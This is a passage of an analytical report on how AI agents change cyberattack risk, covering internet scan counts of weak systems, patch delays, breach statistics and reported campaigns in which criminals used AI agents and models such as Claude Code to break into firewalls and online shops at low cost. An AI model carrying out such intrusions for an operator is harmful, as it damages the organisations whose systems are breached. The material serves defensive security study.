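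The extra risk should therefore be greatest for systems that are slightly too unusual for a script to exploit and offer slightly too little money to be worth a criminal's time. A scan that counts systems with factory passwords would miss many of these and include many that scripts have already exploited.

### Familiar weaknesses

People who investigate or defend against AI agents often stress how ordinary the attacks are. Jack Cable, co-founder of the security company Corridor, helped write a report on agents that had targeted government websites. He told Axios in October that the hacks were "quite limited, quite rudimentary" and that models were mostly exploiting kinds of weakness that defenders have "known about for decades" (Sabin, 2026, *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*). Michael Morgenstern, a partner at DayBlink Consulting, told Sabin that none of the attacks were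 new, "but now a single person with AI can run them at scale."

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises organisations on security, has a similar view. Its advice on attacks by agents is titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Its annual review, in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), predicts that AI will make attackers faster and more efficient and let them work at larger scale, but will probably not change their basic goals. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that can find and exploit longstanding weaknesses.

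These statements support the claim that agents can do harm with old methods, but they don't show that old methods will do more harm than new ones. In its warning about cheap technology, the NCSC also predicts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and some of those might take considerable skill.

### Getting paid

Breaking into accounts easily doesn't guarantee a profit. Herley noted that a thief with a bank password still needs a way to move the money, because banks reverse fraudulent transfers once they discover them. The thief usually needs a "mule", who accepts the stolen money and sends it on in a way that nobody can reverse, and each mule can be used for only one or two thefts. If the supply of mules is what limits theft, an agent that steals a thousand times as many passwords may earn its owner hardly any more. Herley also cites an estimate that a network of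 hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million.

This limit is weaker for ransomware, since the victim sends the payment and criminals can already get ready-made extortion tools. Carlini and colleagues add that Bitcoin has made illicit payments easier. But someone still has to persuade victims to pay, and if criminals send many small ransom demands, they might earn less per victim than they did from the first few.

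Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in September that software makers had issued updates at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. If criminals had only been waiting for attacks to become cheap, one would expect some sign of a rise by then. They may be slow to change a business that works. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief whom Martin quotes, expects AI-enabled attacks to grow because attackers can use the technology more freely than defenders can.

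## How many weak systems are online and how long they stay weak

Nobody has a count of the weak targets on the internet. Researchers can count exposed systems fairly well and can often tell which software they run, but they usually have to infer whether an attacker could get in with basic techniques. They have better evidence on how long weaknesses last, at least in organisations that keep track of their own machines.

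### How a scan becomes a count

Scanning the whole internet became much easier in 2013, when researchers released ZMap, a free program that can contact all of the roughly four billion addresses in the internet's older, still dominant addressing system. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) identified 307 research papers based on data collected with the program. Security companies use ZMap to show customers what they have left exposed, and several governments use scan data to warn organisations about risks. Attackers also use ZMap, and between 2021 and 2023 the makers of two botnets (networks of hijacked devices) built it into their malware.

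A scanner first sends a short message to an address and records whether anything answers. Network equipment often answers for addresses that have no service, so the scanner returns to the addresses that answered and starts a proper exchange, as a browser or mail program would. The reply usually reveals the kind of service, and often the product and its version. An analyst then looks up the version in a list of published flaws and, if it has a serious one, counts the system as vulnerable without contacting it again.

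Censys, a company that grew out of research at the University of Michigan, runs one of the largest scanning operations. *Censys* (Durumeric, Clark and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company checks every service it knows about at least once a day and drops any that has not responded for 72 hours. It identifies the products behind these services by comparing their replies with about 10,000 known patterns. Censys lists 794 million services, up from 275 million in 2015.

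A computer can offer services on about 65,000 numbered channels, called ports, and most services don't use the traditional ones. Durumeric and colleagues estimate that Censys detects 98% of the services on the ten busiest ports but only 62% of all services. Its total is therefore too low, and most of the services it misses are on unusual ports.

### Counts from 2026

Most of those 794 million services are websites and other services their owners meant to be public, so counts of specific types are more useful.

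Servers running FTP, an old file-transfer protocol, are one of the larger classes of weak systems online. Censys found about 5.95 million of them in April 2026, 40% fewer than in 2024, according to VPN Central's *Nearly 6 million internet-facing FTP servers remain exposed in 2026, Censys warns* (2026). Censys saw no sign of encryption on some of them, but cautioned that this doesn't prove they send passwords unencrypted.

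A smaller class consists of web servers that their maker no longer supports. In March, the non-profit organisation Shadowserver found more than 511,000 such Microsoft IIS servers in its daily scans (*Over 511 000 End-of-Life Microsoft IIS instances seen in our daily scans*, 2026). More than 227,000 of them were also past the period of extended security updates. Shadowserver now marks such machines in the reports it sends to network owners.

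The number of exposed AI tools is growing fastest. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*, reports that Censys found 44 AI-related products at 164,088 addresses in October 2025 and at 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63%. One self-hosted AI agent added a control panel on January 5, 2026. Censys found two of these panels on the public internet six days later and 85,478 by April 7, so an estimate of the danger based on the January count would have been far too low three months later.

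The number of industrial control systems, the computers that run equipment such as pumps and substations, hardly changed. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) puts the total at about 134,000 in early 2026, up from 129,000 in 2024. More than 80% of them also run an ordinary service such as a web page or remote login, so, as Pogorelec points out, an attacker may not need to understand industrial equipment.

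| Class of exposed system | Number | Date | What the number leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| File-transfer servers | 5.95 million | April 2026 | How many have a weak password or none |
| Web servers past the end of support | 511,000 | March 2026 | How many have a flaw that attackers can use |
| AI tools | 267,915 | July 2026 | How many require a login |
| Industrial control systems | 134,000 | Early 2026 | How many an outsider could operate |

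Each of these counts may include systems that are not weak targets. A file-transfer server with a strong password may be quite safe, and an industrial controller may respond to a scanner without accepting commands from it.

The closest figure to a count of weak targets is for the most common of the AI tools, a program for automating office tasks that runs on 113,926 of the machines. It is a valuable target because it stores passwords for the other services it connects to. Of the servers whose version was visible, 76.1% were running one with at least one flaw rated 9.0 or higher on the standard ten-point severity scale. But some severe flaws are hard to exploit, and others have no working attack in circulation, so the weak targets could be most of these machines or a small minority.

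### What the counts get wrong

Defenders set up honeypots, decoys that imitate vulnerable systems, to attract attackers and record what they do. Scanners often count these decoys as real systems. SecurityWeek describes a year-long study of apparent industrial control systems in which researchers judged about 15% to be probable honeypots in April 2024 and 25% in January 2025. Growth in the number of industrial systems found online could therefore be partly due to honeypots.

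Some scanning companies also label machines carelessly. Durumeric and colleagues found that one search engine identified a type of industrial controller by looking for the words "operating" and "system" in the reply. It reported about 216,000 of these controllers, of which roughly 2,600 were real.

Old and duplicate records can inflate a total just as badly. Durumeric and colleagues looked up 10,000 random addresses in five search engines, then contacted the listed services to see which still existed. One engine advertised 3.5 billion services, but only 10% of those in the sample answered. In two others, more than a third of the records were duplicates. Censys came out best, with 92% answering, but most of the researchers work there and had an interest in the result. Still, rechecking a random sample is a fair method, and the gaps are too large for a slight bias to explain.

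Search engines for internet-connected systems can give very different counts of the same class of system. In spring 2024, Censys listed more than 6.5 million servers hosting databases, while another engine listed 340,000.

Censys also revises its own figures. Censys (2026) counted over 294,000 addresses with exposed AI tools in a preview of its annual report, up from about 183,000. The final report lowered both numbers by about a tenth, although it covered one more product. The growth rate changed only slightly, from 61% to 63%. In August, Censys also removed some machines from its industrial count because they probably weren't industrial devices. Trends from a single scanner are probably more reliable than its totals, since many of the same errors affect every year's count.

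A scanner that relies on version numbers can count a repaired server as vulnerable, because some suppliers fix a flaw in an old version without changing the number that the software reports. The 76.1% figure above also leaves out servers that don't reveal their version, and these could be better or worse maintained than the rest.

One organisation can also have many vulnerable addresses. Durumeric and colleagues mention companies with hundreds of thousands of exposed machines and services, so a thousand vulnerable addresses might belong to a thousand clinics or to one company. A device on a mobile network may also change its address, and a scanner that keeps old records will count it twice.

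Most devices in homes and offices don't appear in the counts because they share one public address through a router. *Calcium Vulnerability Scanner (CVS)* (2019) notes that this makes scanning useless for most of them. They aren't exposed, but an intruder who takes over one machine on the network can often reach them, so the damage from one weak target may extend to devices no scan has recorded.

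The most serious gap is that scans can't show which systems still have default or easily guessed passwords, the weaknesses that take the least skill to exploit. A lawful scan can find a camera's login page, but it can't test whether the factory password still works. Censys never exploits a flaw or tries to get past a login, and in many countries it would be a crime to enter someone else's device without permission, even with the password printed in its manual. Scans do better when there is no login at all. In October 2024, Censys found control screens for the water systems of 268 American towns and cities that anyone could operate without a password.

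Without a reliable count of weak systems, people who think weak targets drive the risk can't say how many there are, and people who think the easy targets are mostly gone can't show that from scans. Scans also don't show what a system is worth to an attacker. A system that attackers have ignored because it holds nothing worth stealing looks the same in a scan as one that holds a hospital's records.

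### How long weaknesses last

Organisations that scan their own machines from the inside have much better data, and many share it with Verizon, the telecoms company, for its annual study of breaches. One measure in the study uses a public list, maintained by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, of flaws that attackers have already exploited. According to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

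The median organisation had 50% more of these flaws to fix than in the previous year, so the decline doesn't seem to come from less effort. Verizon blames it on the increase in flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*, which gives the sample as 13,000 organisations.

The security company Qualys, which supplies data to Verizon, counts every flaw on every machine separately, and its figures are somewhat more encouraging. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of these cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% a year earlier. The two sets of figures are compatible, because a company that repairs 99 machines out of 100 has closed nearly all its cases but hasn't fully fixed the flaw. An attacker can still get in through the last machine, which is roughly how Equifax lost its records.

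The number of cases in Qualys' data grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organisations closed more of them in 2025 than ever before and still fell further behind. Abbasi expects about 9% of the cases, or 47 million, to stay open for the foreseeable future. Even the best organisations fix only 30% to 40% of their cases in the first week. Verizon, quoted by runZero, suggests that this may be close to the limit of what current processes can achieve.

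Qualys sells software for fixing flaws, so it benefits if the backlog looks alarming. Its data may still understate how long systems stay weak, because its customers at least pay somebody to look for problems. But many of the 47 million cases must be on laptops and internal servers that outsiders can't reach. Organisations also seem to take more care with equipment that faces the internet. According to ASIS International's summary of Verizon's previous report, they had fully fixed about 54% of the flaws in such equipment, compared with 38% of all listed flaws.

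Misconfigurations appear to last much longer than software flaws. Verizon found that outside suppliers took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions in their cloud accounts. They fixed half of the cases of missing or badly set up two-factor login within a month, but only 23% of the suppliers ever fixed all of theirs. Cloud accounts usually have an administrator, so cameras and routers that nobody manages may well stay weak for even longer.

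Scans from outside can track machines whose owners share no data. Pogorelec reports Censys' results for four business products between January 2024 and May 2026. Owners of one product, a tool for building software, upgraded 5% to 9% of the exposed machines each month, and news of a flaw made little difference. Owners of a file-transfer product upgraded a median of 1.9% a month until a ransomware gang began claiming victims.

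If every machine had the same chance of being upgraded each month, half would still be running the old version after about seven months at a 9% chance, 13 months at 5%, and three years at 1.9%. In practice, careful owners upgrade repeatedly while others never do, so the worst machines stay outdated longer than this. In all four products, the share of machines on the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less in more than two years. Censys thinks the owners have probably abandoned these machines.

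Attackers work faster than defenders patch. When Durumeric and colleagues put 100 decoys online, Censys found their services in about 12 hours on average, and attackers can scan just as quickly. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) warns that criminals are using AI to cut the time needed to exploit a newly published flaw from months to hours. Whether a fix takes 32 days or 43 makes little difference against an attacker that fast, because the machine is still unpatched when the attack comes. Machines that stay unpatched for much longer matter more for slower or less skilled attackers, who can arrive a year late and still find them open.

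### Whether warnings lead to fixes

In *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014), a study of a serious flaw in widely used encryption software, Durumeric, Li and colleagues tested whether neglected systems get fixed when their owners are warned. About three weeks after the flaw became public, they emailed a randomly chosen half of the network operators whose machines were still vulnerable, then waited more than a week before emailing the rest. In the meantime, 39.5% of the operators who had received the email patched, compared with 26.8% of those who hadn't. The warning helped, but most of the operators who got it still hadn't patched by then.

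CISA has run a similar scheme since 2023 that warns organisations about exposed flaws ransomware gangs are known to use. It sent 1,754 warnings in the first year. In 852 cases, or 49%, the owner then patched the device, protected it in some other way or took it offline. Some of these owners would probably have acted anyway, but CISA had no comparison group from which to estimate how many.

The water systems are the most successful example. The US Environmental Protection Agency and state officials worked with the utilities to take more than 97% of the exposed control screens off the internet. The task was unusually easy in some respects, because there were only a few hundred towns to contact, officials knew whom to call, and the danger of an open control screen for a town's water supply is easy to explain.

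Officials who find an exposed industrial system often don't know whom to call. Censys found that about 70% of these systems are on consumer and mobile networks, often connected through a cellular modem at a pump house or a remote well. Public records for the system's IP address name the phone company, which has no authority over the equipment. The utility may not know about the modem if a contractor installed it and nobody recorded it. In July 2026, CISA warned that attackers were changing the passwords on exposed industrial controllers to lock out their operators. Some of these attacks led to boil-water notices.

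Warnings therefore work best for organisations that are easy to find and have someone who can act. The systems still weak after a round of warnings will tend to be those with no identifiable owner, so more emails won't help much.

### AI and neglected machines

If they worked well enough, AI tools that repair flaws, such as Google's CodeMender, might reduce the number of weak targets even as agents got better at attacking. This is a reasonable hope for software that updates itself, such as a browser, because the maker can send a repair to most users within days.

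Owners of the oldest software versions that Censys tracked could have installed newer ones all along but didn't, so a shortage of patches was not the main problem for machines in the long tail. Web servers past the end of extended support are even worse off because their maker no longer issues patches for them, and patching a machine does not change its factory password.

AI could make these machines weaker, because attackers learn about flaws from published repairs. If AI triples the number of flaws that makers discover and repair, a well-run company that can keep up ends up safer, while an abandoned server has three times as many publicly known flaws. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) raises the worry that AI will find flaws faster than organisations can patch them. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* similarly argues that reports of flaws are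 multiplying while the capacity to fix them has stagnated. Tenable sells help with this problem, but Verizon's figures also support this worry, and they come from 2025, before the newest models began adding to the number of flaws to fix.

AI might also install the repairs. Abbasi recommends systems that test and apply them without waiting for a person to approve each one, which could considerably shorten the delay in companies that use them. But such a system can only repair machines it has permission to control, and an organisation that has forgotten about a server is unlikely to have connected that server to the system. An agent might be more useful for tracing owners. It could work out from a login page or a certificate which utility a pump belongs to, though somebody at the utility would still have to make the change.

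Old technology does eventually fall out of use, as the 40% drop in file-transfer servers shows. But people are putting new systems online without much care, and AI tools are among the fastest-growing examples. Weak targets are therefore unlikely to disappear on their own, even if the individual machines change.

Attacks may do more than announcements to reduce the number of weak systems online. After the ransomware gang claimed its attacks on the file-transfer product and CISA added two of the product's flaws to its list, upgrades accelerated sharply. By January 2025, 63% of the machines that Censys could still find were running a newer version. If cheap agents began to attack small organisations in large numbers, many owners might secure their systems, and the agents would run short of easy victims. But the owners would be acting after the first wave of break-ins, and more than a third of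 the machines in the file-transfer example were still running the old version.

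## How breaches begin, according to incident statistics

Scans can't show which weak systems attackers use, but the people who investigate break-ins can often tell. In two large collections of cases published in 2026, the most common way in was a software flaw. That fits either view, because the flaw may have been a zero-day or one whose fix had been available for years.

### Two collections of cases

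Verizon's annual study covers more than 22,000 breaches at organisations in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Nearly a hundred contributors supply the data, including forensic firms, police and insurers. An incident counts as a breach only if data definitely reached someone who had no right to it. Attackers started by exploiting a software flaw in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. The share that started with credential abuse, which means getting in with somebody else's login details, fell from 22% to 13%.

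Part of that fall comes from Verizon beginning to track pretexting as a separate way in. In these cases, the attacker uses an invented story to talk the victim into something harmful, such as resetting a password. Many of them also involve stolen login details, and without the change, credential abuse would have been 16%. The figures also record only the earliest step that investigators could identify. Attackers abused credentials at some point in 39% of breaches, more often than they exploited flaws.

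The other collection comes from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which spent more than 500,000 hours on investigations in 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) and SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) give the main figures.

| First step | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Deceiving someone in conversation | 6% | 11% (by phone) |
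| Using stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Using access from an earlier break-in | Not separate | 10% |

The two figures for software flaws agree closely, but flaws have topped Mandiant's list for six years and Verizon's only since this year. Verizon also collected more data in bulk this year from large, publicly known extortion and spying campaigns. One campaign that exploits a single flaw can add many breaches, so some of the rise from 20% to 31% may come from better coverage of such campaigns.

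Mandiant's last category covers cases where one group breaks in and passes its access to another, which then does the damage, so it doesn't show how the first group got in. This was the most common starting point in ransomware cases, at 30%, twice the share of the year before. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that the first group typically uses unremarkable methods such as malicious advertisements. The median time for the second group to get access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software. A serious ransomware attack may therefore have started with a method that took very little skill.

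Verizon looked for a similar link between leaked passwords and ransomware. About 73% of the ransomware victims it checked had a leak within the year, and half of those had one in the 95 days before the criminals named them publicly. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because small organisations in the data had a median of seven leaks a year, so many would have had one in any 95-day period.

Phishing and pretexting together account for about a fifth of breaches in both collections. SecurityWeek reports that voice phishing was the first step in 23% of Mandiant's cloud cases, and exploits were the first step in 6%. Tests of peak hacking skill barely measure the ability to fool a help desk, and a count of exposed systems does not measure it.

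The table leaves out the easiest targets, databases put online without a login. Verizon counts these as employee errors, and its figures on initial access exclude breaches caused by such errors. It groups these misconfigurations with mistakes such as sending files to the wrong person, and the whole group makes up about 8% of breaches. Security researchers discover most of the known open databases, but Verizon doesn't know how often somebody else had already copied the data.

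### Old flaws and zero-days

The 31% covers both known vulnerabilities and zero-days, so people on either side can cite it. If the victim could have installed a patch before the break-in in 80% of these cases, known vulnerabilities would account for about 25% of all breaches and zero-days for about 6%. If the share were 20%, the two figures would be reversed. Several published figures are relevant to this split, but they count flaws or attempted attacks instead of victims.

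Most of the flaws that attackers try constantly are old. CISA's list of exploited flaws had 1,526 entries in February 2026, and Verizon reports attacks on 991 of them during the previous 12 months. Attackers tried nearly half of the 991 almost every day. Four-fifths of these constantly attacked flaws had been on record since before 2024, which gave owners about two years to install a patch. A SecurityWeek headline reports that attackers exploited 90 zero-days in 2025. Verizon's review of the year also mentions an analysis that found attackers had used 29% of the flaws on CISA's list before those flaws became public.

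Attempts to exploit a flaw can far outnumber the break-ins that result. A program can try an old flaw on millions of machines every day, even though almost all of their owners have fixed it. Counts of exploited flaws can also mislead, because a single zero-day in a popular product may produce hundreds of victims and still count as one flaw.

Zero-days look much more important when they are counted by investigation. The three flaws that Mandiant's investigators met most often in 2025 all began as zero-days in internet-facing business applications. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) reports that at least two groups exploited one of these flaws, in a document-sharing server, before a patch existed, and that three more groups did so afterwards. Several suspected Chinese spy groups began exploiting a second product after its patch was released.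 Someone with rare skill made these systems easy to enter, and slow patching then kept some of them that way. Whether a breach through one of these flaws supports the peak-skill view or the weak-target view can therefore depend on when it happened.

*2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (Rapid7, 2026) attributes most intrusions in 2025 to preventable exposures rather than new zero-days, which supports the weak-targets explanation. Rapid7 is a security company that sells tools for finding such exposures. Missing multi-factor login (a second proof of identity besides the password) accounted for 43.9% of incidents. Mandiant's figure for stolen credentials is 9%. The categories don't match exactly and the companies see different victims, but the gap is large enough that neither number should be treated as typical. Rapid7 also found more use of new flaws, counting 146 newly published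 serious flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71.

Some criminals sell access to hacked companies. In the offers that Verizon examined, an ordinary user's account typically cost about $700 and an administrator's about $1,300. Some sellers offered access through a group of email-server flaws, mostly two to three years after those flaws became public, so old weaknesses evidently still had a market value. The prices also give a rough idea of when an AI agent would pay for itself. If it could obtain such accounts at a cost per success well below $700, its owner could profit by selling them, without having to negotiate a ransom.

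Attackers don't use every old flaw. Verizon fitted a model to six years of data on about 1,000 flaws and found that the longer a flaw has gone unused, the less likely attackers are to return to it. After about a year without attacks, a flaw is about as likely to be exploited as one that nobody has ever exploited. Verizon attributes this to a limit on how many exploits and scanning systems attackers can maintain at once, and adds that AI could remove this limit. If so, agents could make neglected flaws dangerous again without finding new ones.

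### How the time to exploit became negative

Google measures the average time between the release of a patch and the first attacks on the flaw it fixes. Help Net Security reports that this average fell from 63 days in 2018 to –1 day in 2024, and that Google estimates it at –7 days for 2025. A negative value means that, on average, attacks began before the patch was available.

An invented example with four flaws shows how such an average can arise:

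| Flaw | First known attack | Days |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 days before the patch | –60 |
| B | 10 days before the patch | –10 |
| C | 14 days after the patch | 14 |
| D | 28 days after the patch | 28 |

The total is –28 days, so the mean is –7 days, but the median is plus two days. Attackers exploited half of the flaws only after a patch was available. The mean is lower than the median because it includes one zero-day that spies used quietly for two months.

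The mean leaves out the many flaws that nobody ever attacks, and it gives each exploited flaw the same weight, whether it had one victim or ten thousand. If flaw A had three victims before its patch and 3,000 afterwards, it would still count as –60. Attackers may well strike routinely before a patch is released, as Kutscher infers from the mean of –7 days, but the mean doesn't prove it.

The fall since 2018 is still large enough to matter. It could come from more zero-days, from faster attacks on flaws that already have patches, or from investigators getting better at spotting early attacks. Either of the first two would leave a company that relies on patching within a month more exposed, but only more zero-days would clearly support the view that rare skill drives the risk.

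### What attackers asked AI to do

For its 2026 study, Verizon worked with Anthropic to find out how attackers had used Claude. The data covered 793 people or groups that Anthropic had taken action against for malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. Anthropic matched their requests to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The median attacker sought help with about 15 techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50.

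Of the techniques for gaining initial access, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. Phishing's share of breaches has hardly changed in recent years, so Verizon suspects that AI-written messages haven't made attacks on organisations more successful. That is a reasonable guess, but phishing's share would also stay the same if AI doubled the number of successful attacks of every kind.

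Verizon also checked how unusual the techniques were by counting the known hacking programs that already used each one. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique used by one program or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers do familiar things faster and on a larger scale.

This supports the weak-target view less than it seems. The catalogue sorts attacks by method, so breaking into a web server through a ten-year-old flaw and breaking in through a zero-day count as the same technique. An attacker who used AI to discover a new flaw could therefore look conventional in these numbers. The numbers show that attackers rarely used AI for exotic methods, but not that the targets were weak.

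Anthropic's longer analysis, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), covers 832 banned accounts. It found that 69% had used Claude to develop tools such as malware, while only 6.5% had used it to move through a victim's network. But the share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, as more attackers sought help with work inside networks. Better detection may explain some of the rise. The sample includes only people Anthropic caught and whose activity it could describe in detail, so it leaves out anyone who hid well or used another company's model.

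These statistics predate the much stronger agents of 2026. Verizon's breach data end in October 2025, and Mandiant's investigations end that December. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when AI directly caused breaches, and attributes most successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. The statistics are best read as a baseline, since they mostly show how people broke in when they still did most of the hacking themselves.

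### Which break-ins go uncounted

In an appendix to the Verizon study, the risk expert Tony Martin-Vegue warns readers not to mistake its percentages for probabilities. Ransomware appeared in 48% of breaches, but that doesn't mean a company has a 48% chance of being hit. An attack enters the data only if it succeeds, somebody notices it, and the details reach one of Verizon's contributors. Verizon puts its margin of error for breaches at 0.9 percentage points at most, but that covers only chance variation in the sample, so it doesn't account for kinds of break-in that rarely reach the sample.

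Incident statistics probably miss many weak targets. Verizon excludes attacks on individuals that harm no organisation, so a hijacked camera in someone's home doesn't count. A hijacked device also doesn't count as a breach if no data leaks. Verizon's scans found between 45,000 and 50,000 outdated wireless modems with a control page open to the internet, and it warns that attackers use such equipment to hide where their attacks come from. The owner of a hijacked modem may never notice, and if the attackers use it to reach a bank, the statistics will include only the bank.

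Mandiant's cases are biased in a different way, because they come from its own investigations, which clients usually pay for. Organisations that can afford this help are probably larger than average and more likely to have fixed obvious weaknesses. If so, attackers would need exploits more often to break into them than into a typical small firm.

Mandiant's percentages are likely to underrepresent the most sophisticated attacks as well as the pettiest ones. Help Net Security notes that they cover only investigations that identified how the attacker got in, which is hardest to do when skilled intruders stay hidden. In cases involving one stealthy backdoor, the intruders went unnoticed for an average of 393 days. Organisations commonly keep their logs for only 90 days, so the record of the break-in was gone by the time anyone looked.

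Criminals also distort the record. Verizon compared the victim lists that ransomware gangs publish with payments to the gangs' known cryptocurrency wallets. The median gang received about 9 payments for every 100 victims it named, whereas 31% of victims paid in cases that Verizon could follow more directly. Gangs sometimes leave quick payers off their lists, which would explain part of the gap, but Verizon also suspects that they invent victims to look more successful.

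### What insurers can add

Breach counts alone don't show whether a weakness makes a company more likely to be hacked, because they leave out the companies that weren't. If 60% of hacked companies had a remote-login service exposed to the internet, that would suggest a higher risk if only 20% of all companies had one, but not if 60% did. Insurers can make this comparison because they also know about customers who never made a claim, whereas investigators see only the companies that called for help.

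Coalition, a cyber insurer, has more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) puts Coalition's 2025 claims rate at 1.54%, with an average loss of $116,000. According to Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026), 58% of claims involved hijacked business email or fraudulent money transfers. All other attacks combined, including ransomware, therefore produced about 0.65 claims per 100 policyholders.

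A rate this low fits Florêncio and Herley's argument that attackers leave most possible victims alone. Policyholders may also be safer than other businesses, since an insurer can turn away the worst-protected applicants. Small losses may never lead to a claim, which would also lower the rate.

The 1.54% claim rate is an average over policyholders with and without exposed services, so it can't show whether exposure raises the risk. If 10,000 of 100,000 policyholders had an exposed remote-login service and made 400 claims, while the other 90,000 made 1,140, the overall rate would be 1.54% and the exposed companies would have claimed about three times as often. The overall rate would also be 1.54% if the same 1,540 claims were spread evenly across all policyholders.

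Even if companies with an exposed service had three times the break-in rate of other companies, the exposure might not be the cause. A company that leaves a service exposed may also train its staff badly, and a large company tends to have both more exposed services and more money to steal. An insurer could compare companies of similar size in the same industry, or follow customers before and after they took a service offline. It would also have to record whether a patch existed on the day of each break-in, to tell whether attackers got in through neglected machines or used a zero-day against well-maintained ones.

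Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) says that businesses are twice as likely to suffer an incident as five years ago, and that spending more on security tools isn't making them safer. Both claims help Coalition sell insurance, which gives it a reason to publicise them. But an insurer also loses money if it misjudges which customers will be hacked, so it has a stronger reason than most security companies to compare customers' risks accurately, at least for its own use.

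## What criminals using AI agents have broken into

In most of the breaches in the 2025 statistics, people did the hacking themselves. Security companies, often using the attackers' own files as evidence, have since described campaigns in which AI did much of the work. Most of these attackers wanted money. They broke into a great many carelessly run systems and a few that a beginner would have given up on.

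### Firewalls with weak passwords

Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker, probably one person or a small group, got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Firewalls control the traffic in and out of an organisation's network. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) found no sign that the attacker had exploited a software flaw. The owners had left the firewalls' management pages open to the internet with weak or commonly reused passwords, and had not required a second proof of identity.

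A firewall's settings contain passwords and a description of the network behind it, so the attacker could often get into that network too. In several organisations they took over the central system that manages user accounts and copied its whole database of login details. They also tried to reach the backups, a common preparation for ransomware, although Amazon did not report any ransom demands. Some organisations owned several of the devices, so there were fewer victims than devices.

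The attacker mostly failed at anything harder. Their notes record services that were already patched and exploits that didn't fit the target's software. They described one victim's most important machines as "well-protected". When an attack failed, they usually looked for an easier victim. The AI models gave accurate commands, but the attacker couldn't repair a broken exploit or change course when a network differed from the plan.

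This is good evidence that a mediocre attacker can do a lot of damage by attacking weak targets. But trying common passwords on login pages doesn't take AI, and an ordinary script could probably have opened the same devices. AI helped more with the later work, writing programs to sort the stolen settings and planning the next moves inside each network. That would normally have taken a larger and more skilled team. The failures may also have happened partly because the AI made the plans and a person of limited skill carried them out. An agent that could test and correct its own exploits might have got further.

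Another operation looked for a single known vulnerability in web software. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes automated tools that scanned millions of targets and confirmed more than 900 break-ins. Even if "millions" means only two million, fewer than one target in 2,000 was broken into. The operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to help run the attack, then sorted through the victims and checked the stolen data.

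### More than 100 companies for about $5,000

Cairn is an open-source program that coordinates AI agents. An operator gives it a target and a goal, and the agents share what they discover as they work. Its author says it was not meant for hacking, but criminals use it for that, and some have put its control panel on the internet without a login. In *Inside Cairn* (2026), Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge reports finding more than 20 open panels that probably belonged to criminals.

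One Chinese-speaking operation probably accounted for 14 of the panels. From September 25, it set agents on online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan, using instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. Reuters identified the victims by examining the Cairn activity itself. Its story in Claims Journal, *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks*, reports that by mid-October the agents had tried more than 1,200 sites and broken into those of more than 100 companies. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours. Fagerland estimated that the hacker had spent roughly $5,000 on AI models, apparently a mixture of DeepSeek and Claude Code.

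These figures give approximate rates:

- success rate: 100 ÷ 1,200 ≈ 8%, or one site in 12
- cost of an attempt: $5,000 ÷ 1,200 ≈ $4
- cost per success: $5,000 ÷ 100 = $50

Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives a similar cost of about $5 per attempt. The success rate is far higher than in the scan for a single flaw, partly because the agents could try many things on each site. The hacker had also picked working shops with plenty of visitors, whereas the scan must have included many machines that didn't run the vulnerable software.

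At $25 an hour, 23 hours of a person's time would cost $575, not counting the roughly 11 failures for every success. The successful break-ins alone took about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work, but the agents completed them in about three weeks by working in parallel.

The $50 covers only the models, not servers or the hacker's time. It is still far below the $700 or so that criminals ask for an ordinary user's account at a hacked company. But control of a website may be worth much less than an employee's account. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, told Reuters that the breached site was standalone and held only product support information. Deere, the farm-equipment maker, had no indication that sensitive data had been seen. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took in total.

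Some of these sites were harder to break into. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, told Reuters that some of the agents' work was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was beyond beginners who run other people's tools. In one case, the agents found no weakness in a big company's public application, so they searched for other machines connected with the company. They found an exposed control panel and a subtle flaw in how it handled data. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they could run commands on the server.

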